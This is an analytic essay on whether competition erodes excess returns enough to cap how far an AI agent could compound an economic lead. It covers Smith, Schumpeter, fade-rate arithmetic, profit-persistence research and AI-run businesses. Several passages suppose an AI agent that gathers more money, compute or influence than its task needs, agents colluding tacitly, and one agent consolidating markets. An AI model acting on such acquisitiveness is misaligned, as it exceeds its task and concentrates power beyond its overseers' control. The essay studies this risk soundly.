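# Competitive erosion of excess returns as a limit on compounding advantage

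## The argument that competition caps an advantage

Competitive erosion happens when an unusually profitable business loses its extra profit to rivals, who copy what it does, move into its market or bid up the price of whatever it depends on. Economists have described the process since the eighteenth century. Some people worry that an AI system that gathers money and other resources might earn a little more than everybody else, reinvest the difference and end up with a great deal. One reply is that competition would erode the difference before that happened.

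Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps with little supervision, runs a chain of vending machines. It starts with $100,000. Comparable operators earn 8% a year on the money they have invested in machines and stock. The agent earns 10% because it predicts slightly better which snacks will sell in which lobby, and it reinvests all its profit in more machines.

The 8% is the competitive norm, the rate of return towards which competition should push everyone in the trade. The other two percentage points are the agent's excess return, what it earns on its resources above what a typical competitor earns on resources of equal risk. An operator who makes 10% by putting machines where vandals often wreck them has no excess return, because the extra two points only compensate for the risk. An agent's edge is whatever lets it earn an excess return. Here the edge is a better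 forecast, but it could also be a lower cost, a good site or exclusive access to a supplier.

The agent's returns compound because it reinvests them, so next year's 10% applies to a larger sum. After ten years the agent holds about $259,000 and a typical rival $216,000, a lead of 20%. After fifty years the agent has two and a half times as much as the rival, and after a hundred more than six times. The ratio doubles slowly, about every 38 years, but if a software business could earn its two extra points every month, the ratio would double in about three years.

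Parts of this example already exist. Within a year, the company Andon Labs went from one AI-run vending machine at the offices of the AI developer Anthropic to shops and cafés where AI agents make the management decisions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). At its San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, 2026, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*). But a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona is still unprofitable. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the fees for running the AI model match or exceed its revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

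One example from trading is Bracket22, a fund that the investor Brian Kelly runs with four AI agents and no human staff. Kelly puts its yearly cost at $30,000 to $40,000, against roughly $5 million for an earlier fund with seven or eight employees. Kelly has published no returns, so outsiders can't tell whether the fund has an edge or is only cheap to run. *He Used AI Agents to Build an “AI-Era Hedge Fund”* (2026), from the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, discusses this gap at some length.

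The argument that a small tendency to gather resources leads to large holdings rests on compounding and on the claim that almost any goal takes resources. An AI agent needs computing power to run, and if it does well, its resources grow and it can do more. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, sets out this reasoning, which does not require the agent to care about its own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more guarded. It finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis that power is useful for most goals, but adds that the thesis predicts less about agents that choose partly on other grounds (though these may still lean towards powerful positions), and that one agent can gain power without taking it from another. Suppose the vending agent is mildly acquisitive, meaning it tends to gather a bit more money, computing power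 or influence than its task needs. If nothing interferes, this surplus compounds like the two percentage points.

### The premises

The argument for a cap holds that something does interfere. It runs as follows, with the condition that would make each premise false.

1. An edge shows up as an excess return. This is false if the edge pays off in something that no rate of return measures, such as political influence or control of the platform on which everyone trades.
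2. Rivals notice the excess return. They will not if its holder can hide it, or if it looks like luck.
3. Rivals who notice it copy the method, enter the market or outbid the leader for what the edge depends on. The premise fails where law, secrecy or scarcity shuts them out, or where they settle into tacit collusion, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement.
4. They do this faster than the edge compounds. A self-reinforcing lead, one that raises its own rate of growth, would make this false.
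5. AI agents of similar ability supply such rivals. That is untrue if one system is far more capable than the rest, or if the apparent rivals are copies of a single system that act together.

Therefore no agent gets far ahead.

In the vending case, copying means that another operator feeds its own sales records to a similar AI model and gets similar forecasts. Entry means that another operator puts a second machine in the same lobby, and prices fall in both. Outbidding can transfer the excess return to the landlord instead of eliminating it. Once several operators know what a busy lobby is worth, they bid up the rent until the landlord receives the two extra percentage points and the agent's return is back at 8%.

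The argument depends mostly on the premise about speed. The other premises are more or less yes-or-no claims, but this one compares two rates, and "far ahead" in the conclusion is only as precise as that comparison. Even when rivals erode an advantage, its holder keeps what it earned in the meantime, which depends on both the size of the advantage and how long it lasted.

The argument carries over from human markets by assuming that an AI agent's rivals are also AI agents. A human competitor who needs months to study a successful product can't check an agent that finds a new method every week, but another agent might. Wallstreetcn's article on Kelly's fund includes the conjecture that traders using similar models and data could crowd into the same trade within hours, where human traders took weeks. The similarity that lets agents imitate one another quickly could also make them likely to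 hold prices up together, so it supports the argument only as long as the agents really compete. The conclusion also applies only to individual agents, because AI systems as a whole lose nothing when AI rivals take away what one system gained.

The premises also do not address how an agent can outgrow its rivals without earning an excess return. Holdings grow at the rate of return multiplied by the share of it that the owner reinvests. A rival who earns the normal 8% and spends half of it grows at 4% a year. An agent with no edge, which earns the same 8% and spends nothing, doubles its wealth relative to that rival in about 18 years. Rivals have no excess return to notice and no method to copy except thrift. Adam Smith made the general point in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776): "Parsimony, and not industry, is the immediate cause of the increase of capital."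 For an AI agent that is unusual in keeping more than it needs, this gap in the argument may matter as much as any of the numbered premises.

### From Smith to Schumpeter

The argument's central mechanism comes from the chapter *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities* in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith wrote that every neighbourhood has ordinary rates of rent, wages and profit, and that a good sells at its natural price when the price just covers all three at those rates. If less of the good reaches the market than buyers at that price want, they bid against one another and the price rises. Other dealers see better profits there than in their own trades and move labour and money across, until the larger supply brings the price down again. The reverse happens when there is a glut. Smith wrote that prices gravitate towards the natural price, though accidents can hold them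 above it for a time.

Smith observed in Book I, *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, that the profits of a successful new manufacture are commonly very high at first, and that competition brings them to the level of other trades once the business is well known. For this to happen, he wrote, people must be free to change occupation as they please, and the trade must be long established and in its ordinary state.

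Smith's exceptions show how the premises that rivals will notice high profits and enter the market can fail, and for how long. A merchant who supplies a distant market may hide the high prices he gets there for several years. A dyer who finds a way to make a colour from materials that cost half as much as usual can keep the secret for life and leave it to his heirs. The owners of certain French vineyards can charge more for centuries because no one can make more of their soil. A legal monopoly lasts as long as the law behind it. Smith also did not assume that rivals would compete whenever they could, because he thought people of the same trade seldom meet without the talk turning to some scheme for raising prices.

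Smith also described a speculative merchant who stays ahead of competition by dealing in corn one year, wine the next and tea the year after. He enters each trade when he expects its profits to rise and leaves when he expects them to fall, so he can still grow rich even though competition erodes each advantage. Smith objected that a few bad guesses are as likely to ruin a fortune as a few good ones are to make it. His objection concerns human foresight, and an agent that found new advantages more reliably than the merchant would be harder to cap than one with a single advantage.

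Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, made the temporary surplus central to his theory. The standard case in his *The Theory Of Economic Development* (1911) is a textile industry that works by hand until one person borrows money and sets up power-looms. A worker at a loom makes six times as much cloth as a hand-worker. The business yields a surplus if three conditions hold: the new supply of cloth does not push the price down too far, the loom costs less per day than the wages of the five workers it replaces minus any fall in the price, and revenue still exceeds costs after the newcomer's own demand has driven up wages and rents. The profit attracts imitators, a few at first and then many. The industry reorganises and prices fall until they again equal costs, so the surplus gradually disappears.

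Schumpeter defined profit more narrowly than Smith. He counted a wage for the owner's work, rent on the owner's land and a premium for risk as costs, so his entrepreneurial profit is close to an excess return, while Smith's ordinary rate is the competitive norm. This is partly why he denied that profits tend towards equality. He saw very different profits in the same industry at the same time, and thought people believed in equalisation because they confused profit with interest. In his account, each surplus disappears but new ones keep appearing, usually in the hands of new people, while old firms become insignificant. *Creative Destruction* (Schumpeter, 1950), a chapter of a later book, treats capitalism as a whole as an evolutionary process.

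He allowed for one lasting case, a trust that need not fear outside competitors, and classed its income as monopoly revenue. He also held that the entrepreneur's profit, though temporary, is the source of most fortunes, so the wealth outlasts the profit that created it. People who cite him for the cap tend to leave this out.

### Why a lead might widen instead

Smith also recognized the common observation that being ahead helps one stay ahead, which counts against this argument. "Money, says the proverb, makes money," he wrote in *Of the Profits of Stock*, and he thought that a large capital with small profits generally grows faster than a small one with large profits.

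Smith's own figures help to show when the proverb holds. A small-town grocer makes 40 or 50% on a capital of £100, though much of that is really wages for the grocer's work, while a wholesale merchant in the same town makes 8 or 10% on £10,000. The merchant adds about £900 a year and the grocer about £45, but the grocer's capital grows five times as fast in proportion, and at those rates would overtake the merchant's in about 16 years. It doesn't because the town is too small to buy more groceries. In a great city, trade can expand along with capital, and a thriving merchant's credit expands faster still.

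If everyone earns the same rate of return, someone ten times as rich as a rival remains ten times as rich. That ratio grows only if greater wealth raises the rate of return, and those who expect AI to concentrate wealth have proposed several ways it could. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which capable agents earn more money, buy more computing power with it and become more capable. Reputation can work similarly, since agents with a good reputation attract more business, which improves their reputation whether or not their work is better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats AI as unlike earlier technologies, with advantages in data and computing power that "systematically eliminate competition over time".

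*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts nearly all of the argument for a cap but still ends with one owner. In its scenario, everyone gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to maximise returns. The agents think alike, and the good ideas are quickly taken. But some markets, such as advanced chip factories, require so much capital and accumulated know-how that newcomers cannot get in, and the agents already there set prices just low enough to keep them out. Only an agent that has grown rich elsewhere can force its way in or buy a stake. The agent whose wealth compounds fastest therefore gets the next-best market, and then the one after that. Human firms tend to grow clumsy as they expand because their managers have limited attention, but the post supposes that an AI firm can avoid this by adding copies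 of its manager.

The scenario depends on that last supposition, which removes one of the usual limits on large companies. It also depends on the barriers around the best markets. The post concedes that proprietary know-how may lose its value quickly when any capable AI can reproduce it, and that clever agents may find ways around a cornered resource. If such barriers usually failed, returns in the protected markets would fall as they do elsewhere, and the agent that got lucky on the first day would keep its early lead without adding to it.

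## How much a fading edge can add up to

If rivals stop a lead from growing, its final size depends on the agent's initial excess return and the share of that return that survives each year, called its persistence. If persistence is 0.62, an agent that beats its rivals by 10 percentage points this year will beat them by 6.2 points next year and 3.8 the year after.

### Adding up the years

Take an agent and a rival that start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they earn. Their growth is easiest to compare in logarithms, because yearly growth rates then add instead of multiplying. (On this scale, an agent that is 10 points ahead of a rival earning 8% is earning about 19.4%.) Write a for the starting excess return and p for persistence. The agent gains a on its rival in the first year, ap in the second, ap² in the third and so on, so the total gain is

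S = a + ap + ap² + ap³ + …

Everything after the first term is p times the whole series, so S = a + pS, which gives S = a / (1 − p). Since S is the logarithm of the limiting wealth ratio, the agent's wealth approaches e^(a / (1 − p)) times its rival's but never exceeds that multiple. The normal rate of return cancels because both earn it.

With a = 0.10 and p = 0.62, the total gain is 0.10 / 0.38, or about 0.26, and the agent ends up about 1.30 times as rich. More than 90% of that gain comes in the first five years. At the same persistence, the vending agent, with only two extra points, would see its lead level off at about 5%.

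The table gives the agent's final wealth as a multiple of its rival's.

| Persistence | 2-point edge | 10-point edge | 30-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 2.2 |
| 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 4.2 |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 1.49 | 7.39 | 403 |

Small differences in estimated persistence greatly change the final lead, because the lead grows exponentially with the accumulated gain. Mauboussin and Callahan of Morgan Stanley (2026), in *Competitive Advantage Period*, put average persistence for US companies at 0.79. *The Persistence of Corporate Profitability*, a chapter of the investment book *Beyond Earnings*, puts it at 0.90, and at about 0.95 for the most persistent firms. An agent with a 10-point edge ends up 1.6 times as rich as its rival at 0.79, 2.7 times at 0.90 and more than seven times at 0.95. People who agree that competition wears down every edge can therefore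 still disagree about whether the resulting lead is worth worrying about.

### Why speed cancels out

An excess return can also shrink continuously instead of in yearly steps. If it shrinks at a fade rate f, the total gain is a / f. This is slightly lower than in the yearly version, because there the agent keeps its full edge for a year before any of it fades. An edge that keeps 62% of its size each year has a fade rate of about 0.48, and the final ratio is 1.23 instead of 1.30. The two versions nearly agree when the fade is slow.

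Suppose an agent gains 1% a day on its rivals, and this edge halves every 30 days. The edge fades at a rate of ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023 a day, so the total log gain is 0.01 / 0.023, or about 0.43. The agent's wealth relative to its rivals grows by a factor of 1.54. An agent that gains 1% a year from an edge that halves every 30 years ends up with the same total gain. The fast agent collects nine-tenths of its log gain in about 100 days, and the slow one in about 100 years. Speeding up earning and copying by the same factor leaves the total gain unchanged.

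A gain of 1% a day would multiply an agent's wealth relative to its rivals by about 38 if it continued for a year. But earning faster only helps an agent if its rivals' copying does not speed up as much. If the agent with the 10-point edge earned ten times as fast while its rivals copied at the old pace, its total gain would be 2.6 and it would end up about 14 times as rich.

Copying could also speed up more than earning does. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which many investors use AI to predict prices. In the model, a profitable trading signal has a half-life of ln 2 / (θ + δ), where θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway and δ is the extra fade from AI traders acting on similar predictions. δ rises with the share of investors who use AI and with how alike their predictions are. When 70% of institutions use AI and the correlation between their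 signals is 0.6, the half-life falls from about 58 months to 18. For a signal that starts out earning one extra point a month, that would cut the final ratio from about 2.3 to 1.3. Meng and Chen tested the model on simulated portfolios and fund returns, so their figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how far it has gone.

### When the cap is high or missing

A fading edge can cap an agent's relative wealth at a level too high to be reassuring. If an agent has a 30-point edge that shrinks by 5% a year, the cap is about 400 times its rival's wealth. The cap depends on the size of the edge relative to the fade rate, so a fade that seems fast for a 2-point edge may be slow for a 30-point one. The formula also takes the starting edge as given. If greater wealth improves the edge, the yearly gains need not shrink at all.

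The sum has no limit if some part of the edge never fades. Suppose that 2 of the 10 points are permanent, perhaps because the agent owns the only good site in town. After fifty years those 2 points alone have made it e^(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7, times as rich as its rival. The 8 points that fade raise this to only about 3.4. The permanent part would be easy to miss at first, when the fading part is much larger. Healy, Serafeim and colleagues (2014), in *Market Competition, Earnings Management, and Persistence in Accounting Profitability Around the World*, cite earlier research on company accounts which found that high returns on assets drift back towards the average, but that a persistent part lets the most profitable firms keep outperforming.

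The limit also disappears if the fade slows over time, though this matters less. Suppose the excess return falls as a / (1 + ct), where t is time and c sets the initial speed. The total gain is then (a / c) × ln(1 + ct), which grows without limit. But a 10-point edge that lost 38% of its size in the first year and then followed this curve would leave the agent only about 1.8 times as rich after fifty years and 2.9 times after a thousand. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) revisits an attempt to fit such a curve to the returns of well-known trading strategies. The earlier work treated departures from the curve as a sign that too many investors had crowded in. The later paper cautions that a falling return does not identify crowding as the cause. The cap is calculated the same way whatever the cause, but an edge that fades because the market has changed is poor evidence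 of what rivals would do to an edge that still worked.

An agent can also keep finding new edges. If it finds a new 1-point edge every year, and each one keeps 62% of its size from year to year, its total excess return climbs to about 2.6 points and stays there. After fifty years it is about 3.6 times as rich as its rival, though no single edge added more than 3% to its relative wealth. Adam Smith's merchant who moved from corn to wine to tea would be in this position if his guesses were reliably good.

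Some AI trading systems aim at this kind of renewal. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that keep revising their library of trading signals. The paper compares this system with other AI systems on large Chinese and American stocks over four half-year periods between January 2024 and January 2026. Signals from one of the others, RD-Agent, predicted returns less and less well in the later periods. AlphaCrafter held up better, as did AlphaAgent, a system that searches for signals few other traders use. *AlphaAgent* (2025) had reported a similar result over five years of Chinese data, in which standard signals lost nearly all their predictive power while the system's own 15 signals kept theirs.

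Fresh data alone may not be enough. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) retrained TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, every week on the latest twelve months of prices, but the model's return relative to its risk still drifted downwards. All of these experiments are backtests, in which researchers run a strategy on past prices, so no rival could see the agent profit and respond. Backtests can show that an old signal has stopped working, but not how long a new one would last once other traders had the same tools.

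A lead can also grow large when new edges go to different agents. For example, two equally able agents might compete for fifty successive edges, with a coin toss deciding who gets each one. Each edge multiplies the winner's wealth by 1.30 before competition erodes it. If the edges split 28 to 22, the luckier agent ends up nearly five times as rich as the other, and a split at least that uneven happens a little under half the time.

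### The lead that remains

As an excess return fades, it adds less to the agent's lead in wealth, but fading does not itself reduce the lead already built. After ten years, the agent that started with a 10-point edge has less than a tenth of a point left, yet it is still 1.30 times as rich as its rival. That ratio will hold as long as both earn and reinvest the same return.

The gap in dollars keeps widening. If both start with $100,000 and the normal return is 8%, the agent is about $64,000 ahead after ten years and $1.4 million ahead after fifty. Almost all of that increase comes from earning the normal return on a larger sum.

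The gap closes only if something shrinks the leader's wealth faster than the rival's. This could be a period of below-normal returns or a heavier drain from spending, tax, gifts, division among heirs or losses. If both spend 3% of their wealth a year, the ratio between them does not change. If the leader loses one percentage point more of its wealth each year than the rival, a lead of 1.30 to 1 takes about 26 years to disappear, and a lead of 7.4 to 1 takes 200. An AI agent doesn't retire or leave its money to several children, so some of the drains that break up human fortunes would not apply to it unless people imposed a substitute.

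### Running out of room

So far we have assumed that the agent can always reinvest its profits at the same excess return. Often it can't, as with Smith's small-town grocer.

The Medallion fund, run by the mathematician Jim Simons's firm, is an extreme modern case. It began with $20 million in 1988, and its yearly returns before fees averaged about 63%. At that rate, the initial $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion in 31 years. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, show that the fund's actual trading profits came to about $104 billion. Its managers kept the fund at around $5 billion for most of the 2000s and around $10 billion from 2010, so most of the profit left the fund instead of compounding.

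Medallion's edge showed no sign of fading. Between 2010 and 2018 the fund earned between 57% and 89% a year on its capital, but its profit stayed at roughly $7 billion a year because the capital was nearly constant. In Guo and Liu's example, a fund that starts every year with $100 and earns 50% has made $500 after ten years. Together with the original $100, that amounts to compound growth of only 19.6% a year. By the same method, they put Medallion's growth at 31.8% a year over the whole period and 19.1% over the last 17 years. They assume that profits taken out of the fund earn nothing afterwards, so the owners' money probably grew somewhat faster.

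Limited room for investment also caps an agent's lead, even if its edge never fades. Suppose the vending agent's forecasts help only in the busy lobbies of one town, which can absorb $100,000 of machines. That money always earns 10%, and anything beyond it earns the normal 8%. The agent makes an extra $2,000 a year and reinvests it at 8%. Its lead over a rival who also started with $100,000 but earns 8% on all of it can never exceed 25%, the two-point edge divided by the normal return. With an excess return of 60 points, close to Medallion's, and the same $100,000 of room, the limit would be 8.5 times the rival's wealth. The agent would have to find more towns or different businesses to exceed the limit.

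Limits of scale can also make an edge look as if it has faded when it hasn't. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models investors who move their money to the managers who seem most skilled. Beating the market gets harder as a fund grows, so money flows in until investors in a skilled manager's fund do no better than they would in an index fund. The manager is still skilled and now controls far more money, but the fund's returns no longer show that skill.

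Researchers disagree about how well this explains real funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz used the star ratings of the research firm Morningstar, where a tiny difference in past returns can push a fund over a threshold and bring in a burst of new money. They found that size hurts performance, but generally by less than Berk and Green assumed and by too little to explain why high fund returns so rarely last. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model also mishandles changes in fund size that come from the fund's own returns. Those changes matter most for an agent growing on reinvested profit.

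Rapid growth can also make excess returns fade sooner. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024), in *Measuring the Moat*, report that when companies with high returns expand their investment quickly, those returns tend to fall sharply afterwards. An agent that reinvests all its profits may therefore have less persistent excess returns than one that withdraws them.

### The competitive advantage period

People who value companies have long needed to know how much a fading edge is worth. Their measure is the competitive advantage period, the time for which a company can earn more on new investments than its cost of capital. The cost of capital is what investors could earn elsewhere at equal risk, so it plays the part of the competitive norm. The economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani put the period into a formula in 1961, which Mauboussin and Callahan simplify to

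Value = profit / k + I × (R − k) × T / (k × (1 + k))

Profit is operating profit after tax, k is the cost of capital, I is the amount the company invests each year, R is the return on that investment and T is the competitive advantage period. A company with a profit of $100 million and a cost of capital of 8% would be worth $1,250 million without any advantage on new investment. If it invested $50 million a year at 18%, five years of advantage would add about $290 million and ten years twice as much. If it invested nothing, even a permanent advantage on new investment would add nothing, for the same reason that Medallion's profits stopped compounding.

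According to *Quantifying the Value and Risk of a Company’s CAP*, another chapter of *Beyond Earnings*, the competitive advantage period is the inverse of the fade rate. An excess return that fades by 20% a year is therefore worth about as much as one that stays at full size for five years and then vanishes. In the wealth comparison the equivalence is exact, because the logarithm of the agent's final lead, a / f, is its starting edge, a, multiplied by its competitive advantage period, 1 / f.

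In company valuation, even a slow fade removes most of the value of an edge. Mauboussin and Callahan work through a company that earns 15% on new investment against a cost of capital of 7%, and grows at 2.5% a year. It is worth $1,464 with no excess return on new investment and $434 more if the excess return lasts forever. A fade of 10% a year cuts the extra $434 to $119, and a fade of 20% cuts it to about $63. The loss is large because much of a permanent edge's value comes from distant years, when a fading edge has mostly gone. The company reinvests only about a sixth of its profit, and an agent that reinvested everything would gain much more from the same edge.

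Analysts can also work backwards from a share price to estimate how long investors seem to expect a company's competitive advantage to last. An earlier report also called *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Johnson, 1997) estimated 10 to 15 years for the US stock market as a whole. *Duration of Competitive Advantage, Cash Flow Period, and Residual Value* (2025) estimates an average of 21 years for companies in the S&P 500, with excess returns fading gradually after that. Both estimates are well above the roughly five years that a persistence of 0.79 implies. Part of the difference is that the S&P 500 consists of large companies, whose returns fade more slowly. Investors may also be too optimistic. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a study of US companies in which about 70% went on to earn too little to justify their share price on the first day of trading.

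Microsoft shows how far a company can depart from a steady fade. In January 1997 Mauboussin and Johnson calculated that its share price implied a competitive advantage period of 17 to 20 years, which would have ended between 2014 and 2017. In March 2026 Mauboussin and Callahan did a similar calculation and got 17 to 18 years. The older method would have given a longer figure, because the newer one allows for some excess return after the period ends. After nearly three decades of competition, the expected end was no closer. Mauboussin and Johnson had written in 1997 that good management might keep the period from shrinking, though this would be contrary to economic theory. They also described IBM, once considered impenetrable, whose implied period shortened dramatically in the early 1990s after changes in its industry and several management mistakes.

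## How fast company profits return to normal

Most estimates of profit persistence come from the accounts of thousands of firms over several decades. Economists follow firms with unusually high or low profits and measure how much of the difference from normal remains a year later, and whether any of it is permanent.

### The regression

The economist Dennis Mueller began this line of research in 1977, and the method in his 1986 book became standard. For each firm and year, the researcher divides profit by total assets, subtracts the average for all firms in that year and then divides by that average. A firm that earns 12% when the average is 8% scores 0.5, meaning that its profits are 50% above the norm. Comparing firms with the same year's average removes most of the effect of booms and recessions. The researcher then fits a line to each firm's scores:

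this year's score = α + λ × last year's score + random error

The slope λ is the firm's persistence, and α is the intercept. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a firm starts with profits 100% above the norm. If α is zero, the excess halves every year, approaching zero. If α is 0.1, profits fall to 60%, 40%, 30% and 25% above the norm over the first four years, and eventually level off at 20%. At that level the excess, x, is the same from one year to the next, so x = α + λx, which gives x = α / (1 − λ). Economists call this the long-run projected profit rate.

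A firm with a positive intercept therefore has a permanent edge, and its lead over a rival that reinvests just as much can grow without limit. The slope measures only how quickly the firm's profits reach their own long-run level. If the slope is near zero, profits could fall within a year to the norm, or to twice the norm and stay there.

### The average fade

Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that about 38% of the gap between a firm's profitability and its expected level closes each year. Their sample covered more than 2,000 listed US firms over 32 years, according to *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2016). That rate corresponds to a persistence of 0.62, the lowest value in the earlier table of final leads.

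Fama and French found that profitability returns to its mean faster from below than from above, so a single rate of 38% probably overstates how quickly a moderately successful firm loses its lead. They also found that profitability returns faster the further it is from the mean in either direction. That would lower the cap on a very large edge, such as 30 points, compared with a calculation using the average rate.

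The "expected level" in this kind of model differs from firm to firm. Using Fama and French's approach, Healy and colleagues estimated it from each firm's size, dividends, debt, market value, industry and country. Tobacco has the highest return on invested capital of the 52 US industries that Mauboussin and Callahan (2023) compare in *ROIC and the Investment Process*, so a tobacco company could return quickly to its expected profits and still earn far more than most businesses. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be biased if the expected level itself contains abnormal profits. The 38% describes how fast unusual profits fade, not whether all firms are heading for the same rate of profit.

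Healy and colleagues applied the model to 48,465 firms in 49 countries between 1997 and 2008, and found that 26% of the gap closed each year on average. The figure was 34% in the five countries with the most competitive product markets and 20% in the five with the least competitive. They ranked countries on factors such as tariffs, restrictions on foreign and new firms, and the ease of doing business. Hong Kong and Singapore ranked as the most competitive, and Russia and Japan as the least. A firm with a return on assets of about 17%, which put it in the top tenth, could expect its return to fall to 5% within four years in the competitive group and seven in the other. When they compared the actual profits of matched firms, the fall took five to six years in the competitive group and almost ten in the other.

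This comparison is probably the best evidence that competition causes some of the erosion, since there is no obvious reason for luck to run out faster in Singapore than in Russia. Healy and colleagues caution that other differences between countries could explain the result. Even if competition explains the whole difference, much of the fading remains unexplained, because a fifth of the gap closed each year where competition was weakest. The two rates also imply fairly similar caps on the lead a company can build. A 10-point edge would end as a lead of 1.34 to 1 at the faster rate and 1.65 to 1 at the slower one.

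How long high or low returns last varies more between industries than between these groups of countries. Healy and colleagues cite Waring (1996) for the view that industry structure affects how long returns last, and earlier work that linked persistence to barriers to entry, product type and capital requirements. In Mauboussin and Callahan's data for 1990 to 2022, the correlation between a company's return on invested capital and its return five years later was 0.46 for makers of consumer staples, 0.25 for information technology and 0.15 for energy. (A correlation of 1 would mean that companies kept their relative positions exactly, and 0 that today's position does not help predict the later one.) Healy and colleagues found that profits faded more slowly for firms with a large market share, but faster in industries where a few firms made most of the sales, so the number of rivals does not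 explain the pattern in any simple way.

Mauboussin and Callahan sorted US companies into fifths by return on invested capital in 2017 and followed them to 2022. The gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 35 percentage points to 15, an average of about 84% of the gap remaining from one year to the next. Over three-year periods since 1990, 48% of companies that started in the top fifth were still there at the end, and 15% had dropped to the bottom fifth.

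### Firms that stay above the norm

The fading of excess profits on average would limit every firm's lead only if all firms' profits faded towards the same level. Mueller's chapter *The persistence of profits above the norm* explains that profits at a single moment cannot show whether they do, because new uncertainties keep creating profits and losses and returns are never equal. A test has to compare the levels that firms' profits approach in the long run.

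In *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), Mueller compared the profits of the 1,000 largest US manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 and found lasting differences. The companies with persistently high profits had large market shares and sold differentiated products, which buyers do not see as interchangeable with a rival's.

*On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* (Cable and Gschwandtner, 2004) used longer records than earlier studies. It followed 156 companies that were among the 500 largest US manufacturers in 1950 and had complete profit records up to 1999. Mueller's regression found that 73 of them (47%) had a long-run profit rate significantly different from the norm. A second method, which separates a firm's underlying trend from cycles and one-off shocks, found 108 (nearly 70%). Both totals include firms persistently below the norm. Counting only firms above it, which are the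 ones with an advantage, the regression found 39 (25%) and the second method 55 (35%).

The methods disagree because the regression weights all years equally and projects where a firm is heading, while the second method estimates where its trend stood in 1999 and can give recent years more weight. American Home Products, for example, had gently rising excess profits for forty years and then a sharp reversal in the 1990s. The regression put the company permanently above the norm, and the second method put it below. When Cable and Gschwandtner held back two years of data and tried to predict them, the second method did better for 100 of the 156 firms, although neither did well. That favours the higher figure of 35%, but this figure describes firms still ahead after fifty years, some of which may have lost their lead since.

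The long-run projected profits of the 55 firms averaged 63% above the norm. If the norm were 8%, that would be a return of about 13%. A firm that earned 13% on all its capital and reinvested all its profits would be about ten times as rich as a normal competitor after fifty years. Few companies can do that, because they run out of investments that return that much.

More recent data also show a minority of companies staying highly profitable. Mauboussin and Callahan found 34 US companies that in 2022 had been in the top fifth for ten years running. If companies changed places at random each year, almost none would be expected to do this. These companies made 2.7 times as much profit per dollar of sales as the average company, and 1.5 times as many sales per dollar of capital. High margins usually come from selling something that customers will pay extra for, which fits Mueller's description.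 But the companies on the list change. Microsoft was on it from 1999 to 2003, and the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond was on it from 2002 to 2006 and went bankrupt in 2023.

### Other reasons for profits to fade or last

Profits can return towards the average even without competition, through regression to the mean. Suppose a firm earns 10 points above the norm, 6 of them from a lasting edge and 4 from luck. Next year's luck is zero on average, so the firm can expect to be 6 points ahead. A researcher with data from only those two years would calculate a persistence of 0.6 and might attribute the decline to competition.

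If competition removes 40% of an edge each year, a 10-point edge shrinks to 6, 3.6 and then 2.2. An edge that was partly luck drops from 10 to 6 in the first year and stays there. Real companies seem to be somewhere in between, judging by Mauboussin and Callahan's correlations. For consumer staples, the correlation between returns one year apart is 0.61. If returns kept fading at that rate, the correlation five years apart would be 0.61⁵, or 0.08, but it is 0.46. For information technology, the same calculation gives 0.09, but the actual correlation is 0.25. Much of what disappears in the first year is probably noise, and the rest fades slowly. A cap calculated from the one-year figure would therefore start with too large an edge and shrink it too quickly.

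Accounting can also make profits appear to erode. If a company books $10 million of sales in December that belong in January, this year's profit is too high and next year's too low, so an excess seems to vanish. Managers can instead use accounting discretion to hide a fade. Healy and colleagues found that in countries where managers manipulate reported earnings more, high profits faded about 3% more slowly and losses reversed about 5% faster than in countries where they do it less.

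Unrecorded assets can make an ordinary return look like a lasting advantage. Accounting rules generally treat spending on research or brands as a cost of the year, even if the benefits last a decade. A drug company with $20 million of profit and $100 million of recorded assets appears to earn 20%. If past research has also left it with $150 million of knowledge that its accounts omit, it actually earns 8%. Mauboussin and Callahan adjusted for this by treating part of such spending as investment, which moved the highest and lowest returns towards the middle. The adjustment cut Apple's 2022 return on invested capital from 162% to 70%. That is still far above Apple's likely cost of capital (they estimate about 9% for companies in general), so unrecorded assets explain only part of its high return.

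Studies in Mueller's tradition also compare firms without adjusting for risk, so some firms that stay above the norm may be earning compensation for higher risk, which would not count as an excess return.

Mergers can lower a company's return without weakening its competitive advantage. Mueller found that they have an averaging effect, which pulls down the profits of companies above the norm. If a firm earning 18% on $100 million pays asset value for an equally large firm earning 8%, its overall return falls to 13%. Its profit is still $10 million above what an 8% norm would give, the same excess as before the merger.

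Leaving out companies that disappeared makes high profits look longer-lasting than they were for the large US manufacturers of 1950 as a whole. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run*, compared 85 of these companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 with 72 that did not. The most profitable third of the survivors started with profit rates 47% above the norm and had a projected long-run rate 35% above it. Among the companies that disappeared, the top third started 45% above the norm, but their projected long-run rate was only 9% above it.

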